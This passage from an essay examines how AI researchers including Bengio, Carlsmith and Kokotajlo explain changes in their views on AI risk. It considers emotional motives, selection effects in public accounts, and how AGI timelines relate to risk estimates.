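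Bengio's story has also changed in emphasis. His 2023 essay focuses on ChatGPT and his shorter timelines, though it also mentions his grandchild. In 2026 he told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome the wish to feel good about one's work, and that love for his children was what moved him. Both accounts can be true. TIME describes his first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. But shorter timelines explain more of his worry in the first account than in the second.

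Bengio thinks similar feelings keep other researchers from worrying, and told Goldman that people in the leading companies suppress thoughts that threaten their self-image. Wiblin objected that sceptics make similar claims about people who are worried, saying they have read too much science fiction or want their safety work to matter. Bengio accepted that people still have to answer each argument on its merits. He went through the arguments in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly for his own benefit, because he would have liked someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

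People may also give whichever reason was on their mind that day. Someone who has just read about timelines, for example, will probably mention timelines. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he finds the whole argument suspiciously specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part it is.

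The people who publish their reasons are also unusual. A famous scientist who turns against his life's work gets interviewed, but researchers who start to expect AGI 15 years sooner and keep the same risk estimate get little attention, and we hear about them mostly from surveys. Public accounts therefore probably make timelines and risk estimates look more closely connected than they are for most researchers.

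Kokotajlo's remark avoids some of these problems because he didn't have to remember what had changed his mind. He only had to compare his timelines with Cotra's and say what he would think if he held hers. But he was still guessing what he would believe with timelines he had never held, and he didn't say how far below 50% his estimate would fall.
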